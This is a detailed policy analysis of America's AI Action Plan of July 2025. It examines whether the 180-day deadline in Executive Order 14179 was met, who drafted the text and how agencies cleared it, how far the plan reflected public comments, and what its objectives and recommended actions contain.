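# America's AI Action Plan: The 180-Day Deadline, the Drafting and the Contents

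## What the order required and whether the plan was on time

America's AI Action Plan is a statement of United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The White House published it on 23 July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term as president. According to the White House (2025), it sets out more than 90 actions for federal agencies, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump had asked for the plan in an executive order signed on 23 January 2025, which gave three of his officials 180 days. Published accounts conflict on whether those officials met the deadline, who wrote the text, how far it followed public comments, and what the plan contains. Whether the officials met the deadline depends on a date that the White House does not seem to have made public.

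### The order and the three offices

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal executive branch, issued without a vote in Congress. It binds departments and agencies within the limits of the president's own powers, and any president can revoke it by signing another. The order that required the plan is Executive Order 14179. Its official text, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), has six short sections.

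Trump signed the order on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Joe Biden's main order on AI. Biden had signed that order, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. Among other things, it required AI companies to share safety information and test results with the government before releasing new models. Trump revoked it on 20 January, his first day back in office, through a separate order, Executive Order 14148 (National Law Review, 2025). Some accounts confuse the two January orders. Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, date the 23 January order to Trump's first day and say it revoked Biden's. The mistake is understandable, because section 1 includes the words "this order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But no later section revokes a named policy, and section 5 refers to Biden's order as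 already revoked ("the revoked Executive Order 14110").

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the repeal cancelled Biden's order but not the actions agencies had taken because of it. For example, the National Law Review's lawyers point out that only a new regulatory procedure could undo a January 2024 health data rule, which requires some transparency about the algorithms in medical software. Section 5 of the new order therefore required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Section 2 states that policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

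Section 4 contains the instruction to write a plan, and it too is a single sentence. It assigns the work to the holders of three White House posts:

- the president's assistant for science and technology
- the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency
- the president's assistant for national security affairs, better known as the national security adviser

These three had to coordinate with the president's assistants for economic and domestic policy, with the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees spending and management across the government, and with whichever agency heads the science and national security assistants thought relevant. The sentence sets no topics or length for the plan, which only had to serve the policy in section 2.

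The order names posts rather than people, so the team could change without an amendment. When the plan appeared, Michael Kratsios was the science assistant and also directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). David Sacks, a technology investor, was the adviser for AI and crypto. The national security post had changed hands since Trump signed the order, when Mike Waltz held it. On 1 May 2025, day 98 of the 180, Trump announced that he would nominate Waltz as ambassador to the United Nations and that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, would replace him for the time being.

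Rubio's name therefore appears with those of Kratsios and Sacks under the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). His title is given there as it is in the order, without the word "acting", which the press release of the same day includes. The National Law Review's *White House AI Action Plan Drops* (2025) gives Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio "primary responsibility" for developing the plan. That is accurate for July, but Waltz was the responsible national security adviser for the first half of the period.

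### Counting the 180 days

The order set a deadline of "within 180 days of this order" but did not explain how to count the days. The usual legal practice, which federal courts apply to their own deadlines, is to start counting the day after the event. That makes 24 January 2025 day 1 and Tuesday 22 July day 180. The National Law Review's lawyers gave the same deadline before the plan came out. The White House published the plan on Wednesday 23 July, one day late by this count.

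If the day of signature counts as day 1, the period ends a day earlier, on Monday 21 July, and publication on 23 July falls on day 182. Publication therefore falls outside the 180 days under any count that starts from the signature.

Other starting points fit the wording less well, but they may explain why people who wrote about the deadline came to different conclusions:

| How the period runs | Last day | Publication on 23 July |
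|---|---|---|
| 180 days from the day after signature | 22 July | One day after |
| 180 days with the day of signature as day 1 | 21 July | Two days after |
| Six calendar months from signature | 23 July | On the last day |
| 180 days from the day after the revocation of Biden's order (20 January) | 19 July | Four days after |
| 180 days from the day after the Federal Register printed the order (31 January) | 30 July | A week before |

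The White House published the plan exactly six months after President Trump signed the order, one day after the 180-day deadline.

The choice of 23 July seems to have had more to do with a speech than with the 180-day deadline. Trump was due to give the keynote address at an AI summit in Washington that Wednesday, and the lawyers who had calculated the deadline as 22 July still expected the plan by 23 July, to coincide with the speech. Politico's *Trump AI Action Plan to slash regulations, streamline permits* (Chatterjee, 2025) cited three people briefed on the plan's contents, who said on Friday 18 July that it would come out the following Wednesday.

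### Submitting and publishing

All of this is based on the publication date, but the order only required the three officials to "develop and submit to the President an action plan". If they had given Trump a finished text on 22 July, they would have met the deadline even if he had not published it until the autumn. The order did not require them to consult the public either, though OSTP did so through a formal request for information. The IAPP says the order gave OSTP the job of consulting stakeholders and "releasing" a plan within 180 days, but section 4 assigns the plan to the three officials and mentions neither stakeholders nor release.

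Whether the plan was on time depends on when Trump received it, and the most likely public sources do not give that date. The plan's cover carries only "July 2025". The White House's press release says that the administration released the plan on 23 July "in accordance with" the January order, a phrase that could refer to the order's requirement for a plan as well as to its deadline. Kratsios's written statement to a Senate subcommittee on 10 September 2025 (Kratsios 2025, in *AI've Got a Plan*) gives the release date but no earlier one. Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser who worked on the plan, published a post about it on the day it came out. The post, Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, describes months of research but does not say when the text went to the president. A dated covering letter may well exist in White House files.

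On 17 July the news site Axios reported that two people briefed on the plan had described it as 20 pages long. In the same article an OSTP spokesperson, Victoria LaCivita, spoke of the plan as still "due to the President". By the next day Chatterjee's sources knew its full title. Trump announced the plan in a speech on 23 July and signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it, so he must have had it by then. If LaCivita's wording was exact, the officials submitted the plan from 17 to 23 July, and on the usual count it was late only if they submitted it on 23 July.

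That makes timely submission plausible but does not prove it, since outsiders could have described a draft before the three officials signed and delivered the plan. The sources' figure of about 20 pages is also slightly below the published text's 23 numbered pages, which could reflect rounding or late additions. There may also have been no separate submission. White House staff who work with a president every day do not always mark when a document has been submitted to him, and the three signatories may have regarded the launch as the delivery, in which case the plan was one day late.

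### What officials and the press said

LaCivita's statement to Axios is the nearest thing to an official reading of the deadline. She said that the plan was "due to the President at the end of July", as the January order called for. She named the right recipient, which most press accounts did not, but her date was imprecise. The period in section 4 runs from the order, which is dated 23 January, so it ended on 22 July. A plan that reached Trump on 31 July would have arrived on day 189. Counting from the order's printing in the Federal Register would give 30 July, which fits her words well, but nothing suggests that OSTP counted this way. More probably she was rounding, or had the planned launch in mind.

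The Washington Examiner's *Trump expected to emphasize deregulation with 'AI Action Plan'* makes the opposite error. After mentioning the 180 days, it says that "That time has now passed". The online article shows no date, but it refers to an AI and energy summit in Pittsburgh as "last week's", and the White House had announced $90 billion of investments in Pennsylvania on 15 July. It also mentions Trump's upcoming speech "on Wednesday", which was 23 July, so it most likely appeared between Sunday 20 July and Tuesday 22 July. On the usual count, the period was still running on all three days. If the day of signature is counted, the statement would be true only if the article appeared on the Tuesday. The newspaper may have counted from 20 January, since it discusses Trump's first-day revocations at some length, and 180 days from that date ended on 19 July.

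In an article published after the release, the IAPP wrote that the plan had arrived "right on schedule". That is a fair loose description, since the plan took half a year and came out within a day or two of its target. Taken literally, it is wrong about publication and unsupported about submission. It also conflicts with the article's own chronology, which has Trump signing the order on his first day in office and would make 23 July day 184.

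Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that the administration had put the plan together "over 180 days as directed". The order set 180 days as the deadline, but CSET presents it as the time the work took.

### What lateness would have meant

A late submission would have had no legal consequences. Under Section 6, the order creates no right or benefit that a party could enforce "at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its officers. Presidents routinely close their orders with this clause. A company or state government with an interest in the plan therefore could not have asked a court to order the three officials to deliver it. When Congress sets a deadline by statute, however, a court may in some cases compel the agency to act.

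Section 4 also sets no penalty for missing the 180-day deadline. The officials must still submit a plan after the deadline, and a late plan has the same standing as one submitted on time. Only Trump had the power to hold the officials to the date, and he could also have extended or ignored it.

The IAPP's article correctly describes the plan as an advisory document without the force of law or direct authority over what agencies do. A delay of a day therefore postponed no legal obligation for anyone outside the White House. The three orders that Trump signed on the day of publication do bind the agencies.

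### The 60-day deadline

The order contained a second deadline, for which the record is much clearer. Section 5 gave the OMB director 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda "as necessary" to fit the new policy, in coordination with the science assistant. M-24-10 governed how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 governed how they buy it. Counted from the day after signature, the 60 days ended on Monday 24 March 2025.

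OMB missed that date by ten days. Its director, Russell Vought, replaced the memorandum on using AI with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), dated 3 April, 70 days after the order. The memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, has the same date, according to the OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026).

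Accounts differ slightly on when the public could read them. In its alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), the law firm Wiley says that OMB released both on 3 April. Villano, in *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*, says the White House released them on 7 April, which was day 74. The difference does not affect the result.

The three officials may have met their deadline privately, but OMB probably could not have met this one that way. The officials owed a document to one reader, who could receive it privately. OMB owed a revision of instructions to every agency, which would have no effect until the director issued it. Wiley's alert also calls the April memoranda the first public deliverables under the order, which leaves no room for an earlier interim version. The phrase "as necessary" gave OMB some freedom over how much to change, and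 it rescinded both texts and wrote new ones, but the phrase did not extend the deadline.

The ten-day delay does not seem to have weakened the force of the memoranda. Section 6 applies to their deadline just as it does to the plan's, so a contractor who wanted the new purchasing rules on 25 March could only wait.

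## Who wrote the plan and how

Three officials signed the plan. OSTP led the work, and Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser, wrote the first draft and kept the master text until publication. Published accounts name different people as the plan's "author" or "architect" because they use such words for all of these roles. Most of what the public knows about the drafting comes from Ball, who described it in three long interviews and an essay after the plan came out.

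### Who gets the credit

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan (Goodwin, 2025), and CSET calls the three its authors. Ball also did so in his release-day post from the White House, although he had spent the previous three months on the text himself. Government staff normally write documents that their superiors issue and answer for. East Carolina University's library catalogue entry for the White House's *Winning the race* (2025) gives the United States as author and adds President Trump, who did not sign the plan.

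Other accounts leave out Rubio. Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*, writes that Kratsios and Sacks "crafted" the plan. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of Sacks's business ties, describes Kratsios as Sacks's co-author. Both may be right about who did the work, since no public account seems to show Rubio working on the text, but he shared formal responsibility for the plan.

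There is little evidence that Sacks wrote the plan. A month before publication, the law firm Mintz (2025) called him the plan's "lead architect" but did not say what he had done. On release day, Sacks said that Trump "directed us to produce this Action Plan" (reproduced by Mondaq), which is consistent with almost any division of work. Sacks probably had considerable influence on the policy, but Ball says the text was written at OSTP, and Sacks held a separate White House post.

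Others give much of the credit to Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI at OSTP and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Law Disrupted's podcast page *Inside White House AI Policy* says he "largely developed" the plan, and the Milken Institute's speaker biography *Sriram Krishnan* calls him "a key architect". Introductions of guests and speakers tend to be generous, and neither of these mentions a particular passage or decision. Krishnan's share may still have been large. Ball says a very small number of people drove the text and does not name them all.

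Ball describes his role more modestly than some others do. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* calls him the plan's "primary author and architect". In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that he was not the sole author, "not by a mile", but that he "held the pen" from a blank sheet to the finished product. In Washington, the person who holds the pen keeps the master text and decides which changes go into it. Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* introduces him as the "organizing author", which is probably the best short description.

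### From a blank sheet to a first draft

Ball says OSTP received the lead role on "day two or three" of the administration. He is repeating what colleagues told him, because he joined only in mid-April, according to Grace Dille of the news site MeriTalk. The January order came on the administration's fourth day.

A week after the plan was published, Kratsios said in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that Trump's advisers had debated whether to write another AI strategy while they were preparing the order, before the inauguration. They concluded that they wanted actions instead. So they had chosen the kind of document about three months before Ball arrived.

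Ball had worked in policy research at the Hoover Institution and the Mercatus Center. Soon after the November 2024 election, he published a list of AI policies he thought the new administration should adopt, and conversations with Kratsios followed. On his last day at OSTP, Ball recalled in *Scaling Laws* that he had heard before his appointment that the job would "heavily involve" leading the drafting (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025).

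He started at about day 80 of the 180. If he really began with a blank sheet, OSTP had collected public comments by then but had no draft. He wrote one in roughly two weeks, which was possible because he had done most of the research before he joined.

| Date (2025) | Step |
|---|---|
| January | OSTP receives the lead role |
| Mid-April | Ball joins OSTP and begins the first draft |
| Late April or early May | He completes the draft |
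| May to July | He revises the text with the agencies |
| Late May | Rubio reorganises the National Security Council |
| About a month before publication | White House offices receive the whole text |
| Just before publication | Agencies receive the whole text |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the plan |
| 11 August | Ball announces his departure |

Ball told Statecraft that the late-April draft was about 75% similar to the published plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he put the similarity at between two thirds and 75%, and compared the draft to a blurry image that the agencies' comments brought into focus. Nobody outside the government can check these recollections without the draft. They suggest that a few people set the plan's direction before most agencies saw it, and that the agencies then changed a quarter to a third of it.

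OSTP has traditionally been the junior partner on technology to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Partway through this work, in late May, Rubio's reorganisation moved many technology matters to OSTP by default, and anything related to AI went to Ball. He thinks this made OSTP stronger inside the White House but perhaps weaker in dealings with the agencies, since a cabinet secretary finds it harder to resist the White House when the NSC is involved. He estimates that OSTP had only 25 to 30 staff when he left.

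### Clearing the text with the agencies

Before the White House issues a policy document, it normally asks the agencies concerned to approve it, a step officials call clearance. White House staff usually hold a meeting of every agency with a stake in the subject. The participants discuss the idea, exchange drafts and comment on the whole text, often over several rounds.

Ball divided the plan up instead. It consists of a few dozen objectives, each with a short introductory paragraph and a handful of recommended policy actions in bullet points. For each objective, he listed the agencies named in the bullets, added any others he thought had a stake, and sent them all the paragraph and bullets. An agency named in one bullet therefore received every bullet under that objective, so it could see its own task in context. Ball describes the result as 20 or perhaps 40 separate clearances running in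 parallel.

The objective on AI interpretability, which is research into why a model produces a particular output, shows how this would have worked. The exchanges over it are not public, and earlier drafts may have named other agencies. In the final text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, it has three bullets:

- The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, should launch a research programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models.
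- The government should make the subject a priority in its next research and development plan. This bullet names no agency.
- Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, the NSF and academic partners should coordinate a "hackathon", an event at which outside researchers test AI systems for weaknesses.

Under Ball's rules, the introductory paragraph and all three bullets would have gone to Defense, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the NSF. Defense, Commerce and the NSF would have had to clear both the DARPA programme and the hackathon, while Homeland Security would have had to clear only the hackathon.

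Agencies sent their comments to Ball, who settled the wording when they disagreed. If Energy had asked to lead the hackathon and Defense had objected, for example, he would have talked to both before deciding. Such disputes were probably common, since Ball told Frazier and colleagues that every agency wanted a mention in every bullet. The White House does not allow Google Docs, so Ball, who later joked that he had been a "human Google Doc", merged the comments from many Word files into one by hand.

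Agencies that appeared more often in the plan saw more of it. Curl's index of the plan's actions has 47 entries, some of them overlapping, for Commerce and the bodies within it, and one for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Ball confirms that Commerce saw nearly everything early, while the FCC may have seen little beyond the five bullets on removing regulation.

White House offices had about a month to comment on the whole text. The agencies received the full text only at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to clear only their own parts.

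### Why Ball avoided the usual process

Ball worried that showing everyone everything would lead to leaks. Officials who dislike a proposal sometimes leak it, he told The Cognitive Revolution, so that senior people read about it in the newspaper, get angry and kill it. He also worried about delay, since more readers would have meant more comments from people whose role and motives he did not know. And he thought a committee of the whole government would have squashed some of the better ideas.

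Ball says his superiors let him design the process because the plan is only advisory. The three accompanying executive orders are binding, so they went through the usual process. Ball also led the drafting of those, and he says they moved faster than executive orders did under Biden, partly because they were short.

With this method, the drafter could overlook an agency that had a stake in the plan, and an agency that saw only its own passages could not point out conflicts with the rest. The method also gave a lot of power to one adviser who, by his own account, has only an intermediate knowledge of the federal government. Ball complained to Statecraft about officials who had sent him documents to clear within two hours and without context. An agency that received the whole plan just before publication could have made a similar complaint, though it would have known its own section for weeks.

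Ball tried to limit these problems by visiting agencies in person and winning over their leaders. He says the discussions led to changes in some actions to suit the staff and money available, and that the published text surprised no agency's leadership. He also defends the usual process, which he considers unfairly criticized and necessary for binding policy.

### The use of AI

Ball used AI to prepare for the agencies' objections. He would describe the general idea of a proposal to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without giving it the plan's text. He would then ask it to respond as a particular official might, for example a long-serving lawyer at the FCC. This gave him a first round of criticism before he spoke to the real officials, and he thinks it saved some meetings. He also used AI for research, mainly to understand which laws allowed an agency to do what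 he had in mind.

Ball says that AI did not write, edit or see a single word of the plan before its release, "at least not by me", though he cannot vouch for everyone who handled the text. The White House bars language models from its computers, and Ball says that unpublished drafts must never go into one. He also says that the ideas did not come from AI, but he mentions occasionally using it to brainstorm, so it may have had a small influence on the content. He credits it with helping a small team finish quickly.

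### Other first-hand accounts

Ball gave much the same account all four times, but these count as only one source. Kratsios supports parts of it. Dille reports that he publicly thanked Ball for his "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan". At CSIS, Kratsios recalled that his team was in the middle of writing when Trump signed an order on AI education. Trump signed it in April, when Ball says he was working on the first draft. Kratsios did not explain who wrote which parts or how the agencies cleared the plan.

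Sacks's release-day statement does not describe the drafting, and no agency official seems to have published an account of it, so the number of parallel clearances, the 75% estimate and the claim that no agency was surprised all rest on Ball's word. He had no obvious reason to invent them, and he volunteers some unflattering details, such as a first interagency meeting he calls "a disaster". But he is judging a process he designed. An agency lawyer who thought the time too short, or who lost an argument over a bullet point, might remember it differently.

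### The podcasts and the technology industry

On the morning of the plan's release, before the text was out, the Associated Press article *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) reported that the agenda "started coalescing on the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires". The agency kept that line in a later version, published by WCCB Charlotte as *Trump’s new AI plan leans heavily on Silicon Valley industry ideas*. The later version also reported that the plan "includes some familiar tech lobby pitches", which the morning version had described only as expected.

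The podcast account is reasonable for Sacks. He co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, which also co-hosted the plan's launch, and he had been attacking "woke AI" for more than a year. The account explains less about Ball, who drew on his own research and writing, and it does not show that podcasters or companies drafted any of the plan. Ball says he met hundreds of people from outside the government, perhaps more than a thousand, while preparing the plan. A public list of those meetings would be better evidence of industry influence than the podcasts.

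Critics were also suspicious of officials' business ties. The Revolving Door Project points out that Sacks kept investments in many technology companies under an ethics waiver, and that Kratsios had been an executive at the AI company Scale AI. The day before publication, 95 labour, parents', environmental and privacy groups signed a resolution against industry-driven AI policy. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which helped organise the resolution, expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", but she had not yet seen it. The officials' business ties show sympathy and access, but they don't establish who wrote a given passage.

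Ball returned to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, when he left OSTP, and later announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a new policy team.

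## What the public asked for and what the plan took up

In February and March 2025, before Ball joined, OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain, and it later published 10,068 responses. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper by House Science Committee staff for a January 2026 hearing with Kratsios, says the plan "incorporates the feedback from more than 10,000 public comments". That cannot be literally true, because almost nine in ten of the comments were about copyright and the plan has no copyright policy. Many of the plan's recommendations do match requests from companies and other organisations, but a match alone does not show that the idea came from a comment.

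The committee staff cited the January order and an April 2025 White House press release to support their statement. Both came out before the plan, so neither can show what went into it. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* similarly calls the plan "the product of" the request for comments. R Street, a think tank, had submitted its own comments.

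### The request for information

A request for information is a formal notice in which an agency asks the public for views. NITRD, a National Science Foundation office that coordinates federal computing research, issued this one on OSTP's behalf on 6 February 2025. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) lists about 20 possible topics, from chips and energy to intellectual property and export controls. Anyone could send one reply of up to 15 pages, by email or post, until the end of 15 March. Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution". OSTP promised only to take the comments "into consideration".

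The White House said in April that the comments had come in over "a seven-week span", but the comment period given in the notice was just over five weeks. The mistake may have come from counting from the January order, which was issued roughly seven weeks before the closing date.

Before issuing a binding rule, an agency must generally publish a proposed version, invite comments and consider them (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Courts also expect the agency to answer significant points, and they can set aside the rule if it doesn't. OSTP had no such duties for the plan. It published no draft for comment, and commenters it ignored had no grounds to sue.

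OSTP does not seem to have published any document that matches comments to the plan's actions. Even written responses to comments would not have proved that the public influenced the plan. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules that found about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Who commented

The first counts were lower than the final one, probably because staff had not finished processing the submissions. The IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* gives more than 8,700 comments as of 18 March, and Mintz (2025) gives 8,755. OSTP published the full set on 24 April, and NITRD puts it at 10,068, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the request.

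Two organisations have published breakdowns of the public comments. The IAPP counted 755 from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, professional associations and academics, and studied these closely. It also counted more than 9,000 from individuals and reports that nearly all of them raised copyright.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that publishes Statecraft, used AI to analyse all the comments. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of them, and about 95% of those concerned copyright. That is roughly 8,850 comments, or 88% of the total.

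Subtracting IFP's count of 9,313 individuals from the total of 10,068 leaves 755, which matches the IAPP's figure. NITRD's page lets readers filter the comments by type of respondent, and both organisations may have relied on those labels. If so, their agreement does not independently confirm the split. IFP then narrowed its analysis to 721 submissions from organisations, which it thought most likely to contain substantive ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. IFP gives no error rate for the AI's work.

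IFP found that more than 90% of the individual comments were very short, negative in tone and without substance. About 40% were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym, although the notice required a name. *From Individual Voices to Collective Insight* (Meyers, 2025), another AI-assisted analysis, found comments of more than 40,000 words, well over the limit of 15 pages in 12-point type. OSTP evidently did not enforce either rule strictly.

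The short comments are good evidence that many people were angry about copyright, but they gave a drafter little to work with. For this reason, Tran and colleagues excluded PDF submissions of less than two pages from their study of the evidence that commenters cite across 40 federal AI consultations.

### What matched and what did not

The IAPP's Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan compared the main themes of the 755 comments with the plan. IAPP's findings fall into three groups:

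- **Requests the plan met:** AI education and job training, more data centres and electricity, and cooperation between government, companies and universities.
- **Priorities the administration added:** action against ideological bias in AI, limits on state AI rules, and more emphasis on chip manufacturing, export controls and military use than the commenters had asked for.
- **Common requests the plan left out:** guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and rules for high-risk uses of AI.

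The comparison is useful but imprecise. It refers to "countless" calls for AI education and "numerous" organisations worried about copyright, but doesn't give the number of organisations behind each request. IFP's figures give some idea of scale and broadly support the first group. Of the 4,784 recommendations, 1,129 concerned infrastructure and 662 concerned talent and education, though IFP could assign one recommendation to several topics.

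The second group is more doubtful. Mintz lists federal override of state AI laws among the commenters' priorities, so limits on state rules were not purely the administration's idea. The American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* names Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, as one organisation that asked for an override. The administration may have added the method, which was to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. Export controls also had support. IFP found 194 recommendations about them, most of them for stronger or more effective controls.

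The plan leaves out privacy legislation because it is a list of tasks for federal agencies, and only Congress can pass a law. That does not explain the lack of rules for high-risk uses, since agencies could have written some under existing laws. IFP counted 605 recommendations on gathering evidence about AI's risks, including standard tests, research into how models work and compulsory reporting of incidents. The plan supports testing and research but places no general duty on AI companies to report incidents.

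In their comments, many organisations supported the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The plan keeps the framework but recommends removing its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, a change few commenters seem to have wanted.

### Three company requests

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, all sent in comments. The American Action Forum's summary makes it possible to follow one request from each into the plan:

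| Company | Request | Matching text in the plan | Another possible origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promote American AI in allied countries while restricting China's access | A Commerce Department programme to export complete packages of AI technology to allies | Biden's export rules, which already sorted countries into tiers |
| Google | Upgrade electricity transmission for AI | Better grid management and upgrades to power lines | Trump's declaration of an energy emergency on 20 January 2025 |
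| Anthropic | Have the government test models for biological and cyber risks | CAISI to lead tests of advanced models for national security risks, including these | The commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI in June 2025 |

Anthropic's request is the closest match. The company had asked for NIST and the AI Safety Institute to work together on testing, and CAISI is that institute under a new name. But the House Science Committee's paper shows that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had already told CAISI to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks when he renamed it in June. The drafters could have taken the idea from Lutnick's department, or they could have had it first, since Ball finished his first draft by early May. Both could also have taken it from the institute's existing work, from Anthropic, or from one of the many other organisations that wanted government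 testing.

The same problem affects almost every match. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can agree with a group's preferences even if the group hasn't captured the regulator. They also report that large computer-based studies have found, at best, weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. A company that makes a dozen requests in line with a government's known views will probably see several in the result, whether or not anyone reads its submission.

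The plan left out some of what the companies asked for. OpenAI and Google wanted the government to defend AI developers' right to train on copyrighted material, but the plan does not do so. Anthropic wanted to encourage companies towards "a common standard of information disclosure", according to Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*. The plan sets no such standard.

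Drafts from before and after someone at OSTP read a given comment would be much better evidence that the comment influenced the plan. So would an unusual proposal or phrase that appears in one submission and then in the plan, but nowhere else. A lack of citations proves nothing, because respondents had agreed that their comments could be reused without attribution.

### Copyright

AI companies train their models on huge collections of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright. Whether they need permission depends largely on fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Several courts were considering the question while OSTP wrote the plan.

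The roughly 8,850 individual comments on copyright focused largely on harm to artists. Organisations were divided. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents rights holders, submitted comments. The News/Media Alliance also commented, and wanted AI developers to license material from publishers. Google argued that developers needed strong fair use protections to avoid negotiating over training data, and OpenAI made a similar case.

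The plan takes no position on intellectual property. According to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), it mentions the subject only once, in a passage on protecting American AI companies from security risks. OSTP cannot have overlooked the subject, since its notice had invited comments on it.

Trump did take a position in his speech at the plan's launch that afternoon. He said an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book, which he called "not doable". He compared training to a person learning from a book. *Trump Says AI Should Be Able to Use Some Copyrighted Material* (Clifford, 2025) also quotes him as saying "you can't copy or plagiarize an article". He objected to negotiating contracts for material that AI only learns from.

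Publishers Weekly thought Trump's remarks on copyright and AI seemed unscripted. Some probably were, but they follow a line that sounds prepared, about "a commonsense application of artificial and intellectual property rules" (IPI, *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*). Publishers Weekly also took his call for "a single federal standard" to be about copyright, but he more likely meant AI regulation in general, because federal law already governs copyright.

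In his speech, Trump took a view close to that of OpenAI and Google, but the plan left it out. Some readers saw the omission as a defeat for the companies. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* calls it a "surprising snub to the AI industry". The Association of American Publishers was pleased that the plan did not include the weaker copyright protection some technology companies had wanted. Its president, Maria Pallante, said the association had been in contact with the administration during the drafting, so the publishers were not limited to written comments.

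The International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* suggests that the omission may reflect the limits of presidential power. This is plausible, since a president cannot rewrite copyright law or decide a court case. But the drafters could have stated a view, as the administration did later. After the speech, officials told Politico that the courts should decide. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that also left the question to the courts. Pinsent Masons' *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration* reports that the administration considered training AI on copyrighted content lawful, and Baker Botts' *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* adds that it asked Congress not to interfere. The drafters may have had the same policy in mind in July 2025, though none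 of these documents says so.

### How Ball used the comments

Ball told Statecraft that many of the comments were "very helpful" and a small number "extremely useful". His main example was a group of specific, practical submissions about power for data centres, which he learned a lot from.

Ball had done most of his research before he took the job, but he could still use the comments to fill gaps. At first he had little time to do more. Reading 10,068 comments at one minute each would take about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, and he wrote the first draft in about two weeks. He could have read more during the revisions, and colleagues may have read some before he came. He had reason to be polite about a public consultation, but the detail about data centre power makes his praise more credible.

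Ball also mentioned comments from groups representing dairy farmers, and said he would never have thought of their perspective on AI. He wanted to include a section on agriculture but did not find enough proposals he felt sure about, so the plan does not have one. Ball considered the comments, as OSTP had promised, but did not incorporate them.

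## What the plan said, compared with common claims

The plan groups its objectives, such as "Enable AI Adoption" and "Invest in Biosecurity", into three pillars. The text published by the White House has 30 objectives and 103 bullet points with recommended actions, most of which name the agencies that should do the work.

| Pillar | Objectives | Recommended actions |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI Innovation | 15 | 58 |
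| Build American AI Infrastructure | 8 | 29 |
| Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security | 7 | 16 |

The innovation pillar covers deregulation, worker training, scientific data and the use of AI by the government and the armed forces. The infrastructure pillar covers data centre permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The international pillar covers exports to allies, controls on what China can buy, and the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities.

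The plan lists 102 different actions, not counting a bullet about national security evaluations that is repeated word for word under a second objective, probably by mistake. The White House's figure of "more than 90" is therefore correct but low. Curl counts 125 to 150, depending on how one treats tasks that several agencies share.

Apart from the early reports of 20 pages, page counts for the plan differ depending on what they include. The text takes up 23 pages, and two empty pages after it bring the numbering to 25. The cover, a page with a quotation from Trump and the table of contents bring the file to 28 pages.

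### Whether the plan is binding

According to its introduction, the plan aims "to articulate policy recommendations" that the administration can deliver. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists the plan as "enacted" on 23 July 2025, which makes it sound like a law.

A few bullets use stronger wording. One begins "Mandate that all Federal agencies ensure" and concerns giving staff access to AI tools. Another begins "Require all institutions receiving Federal funding". Both are still listed as recommended actions, and an agency would need a separate instrument, such as a memorandum or a grant condition, to impose either. The claim is wrong, although agency heads had good political reasons to follow a plan the president had launched himself.

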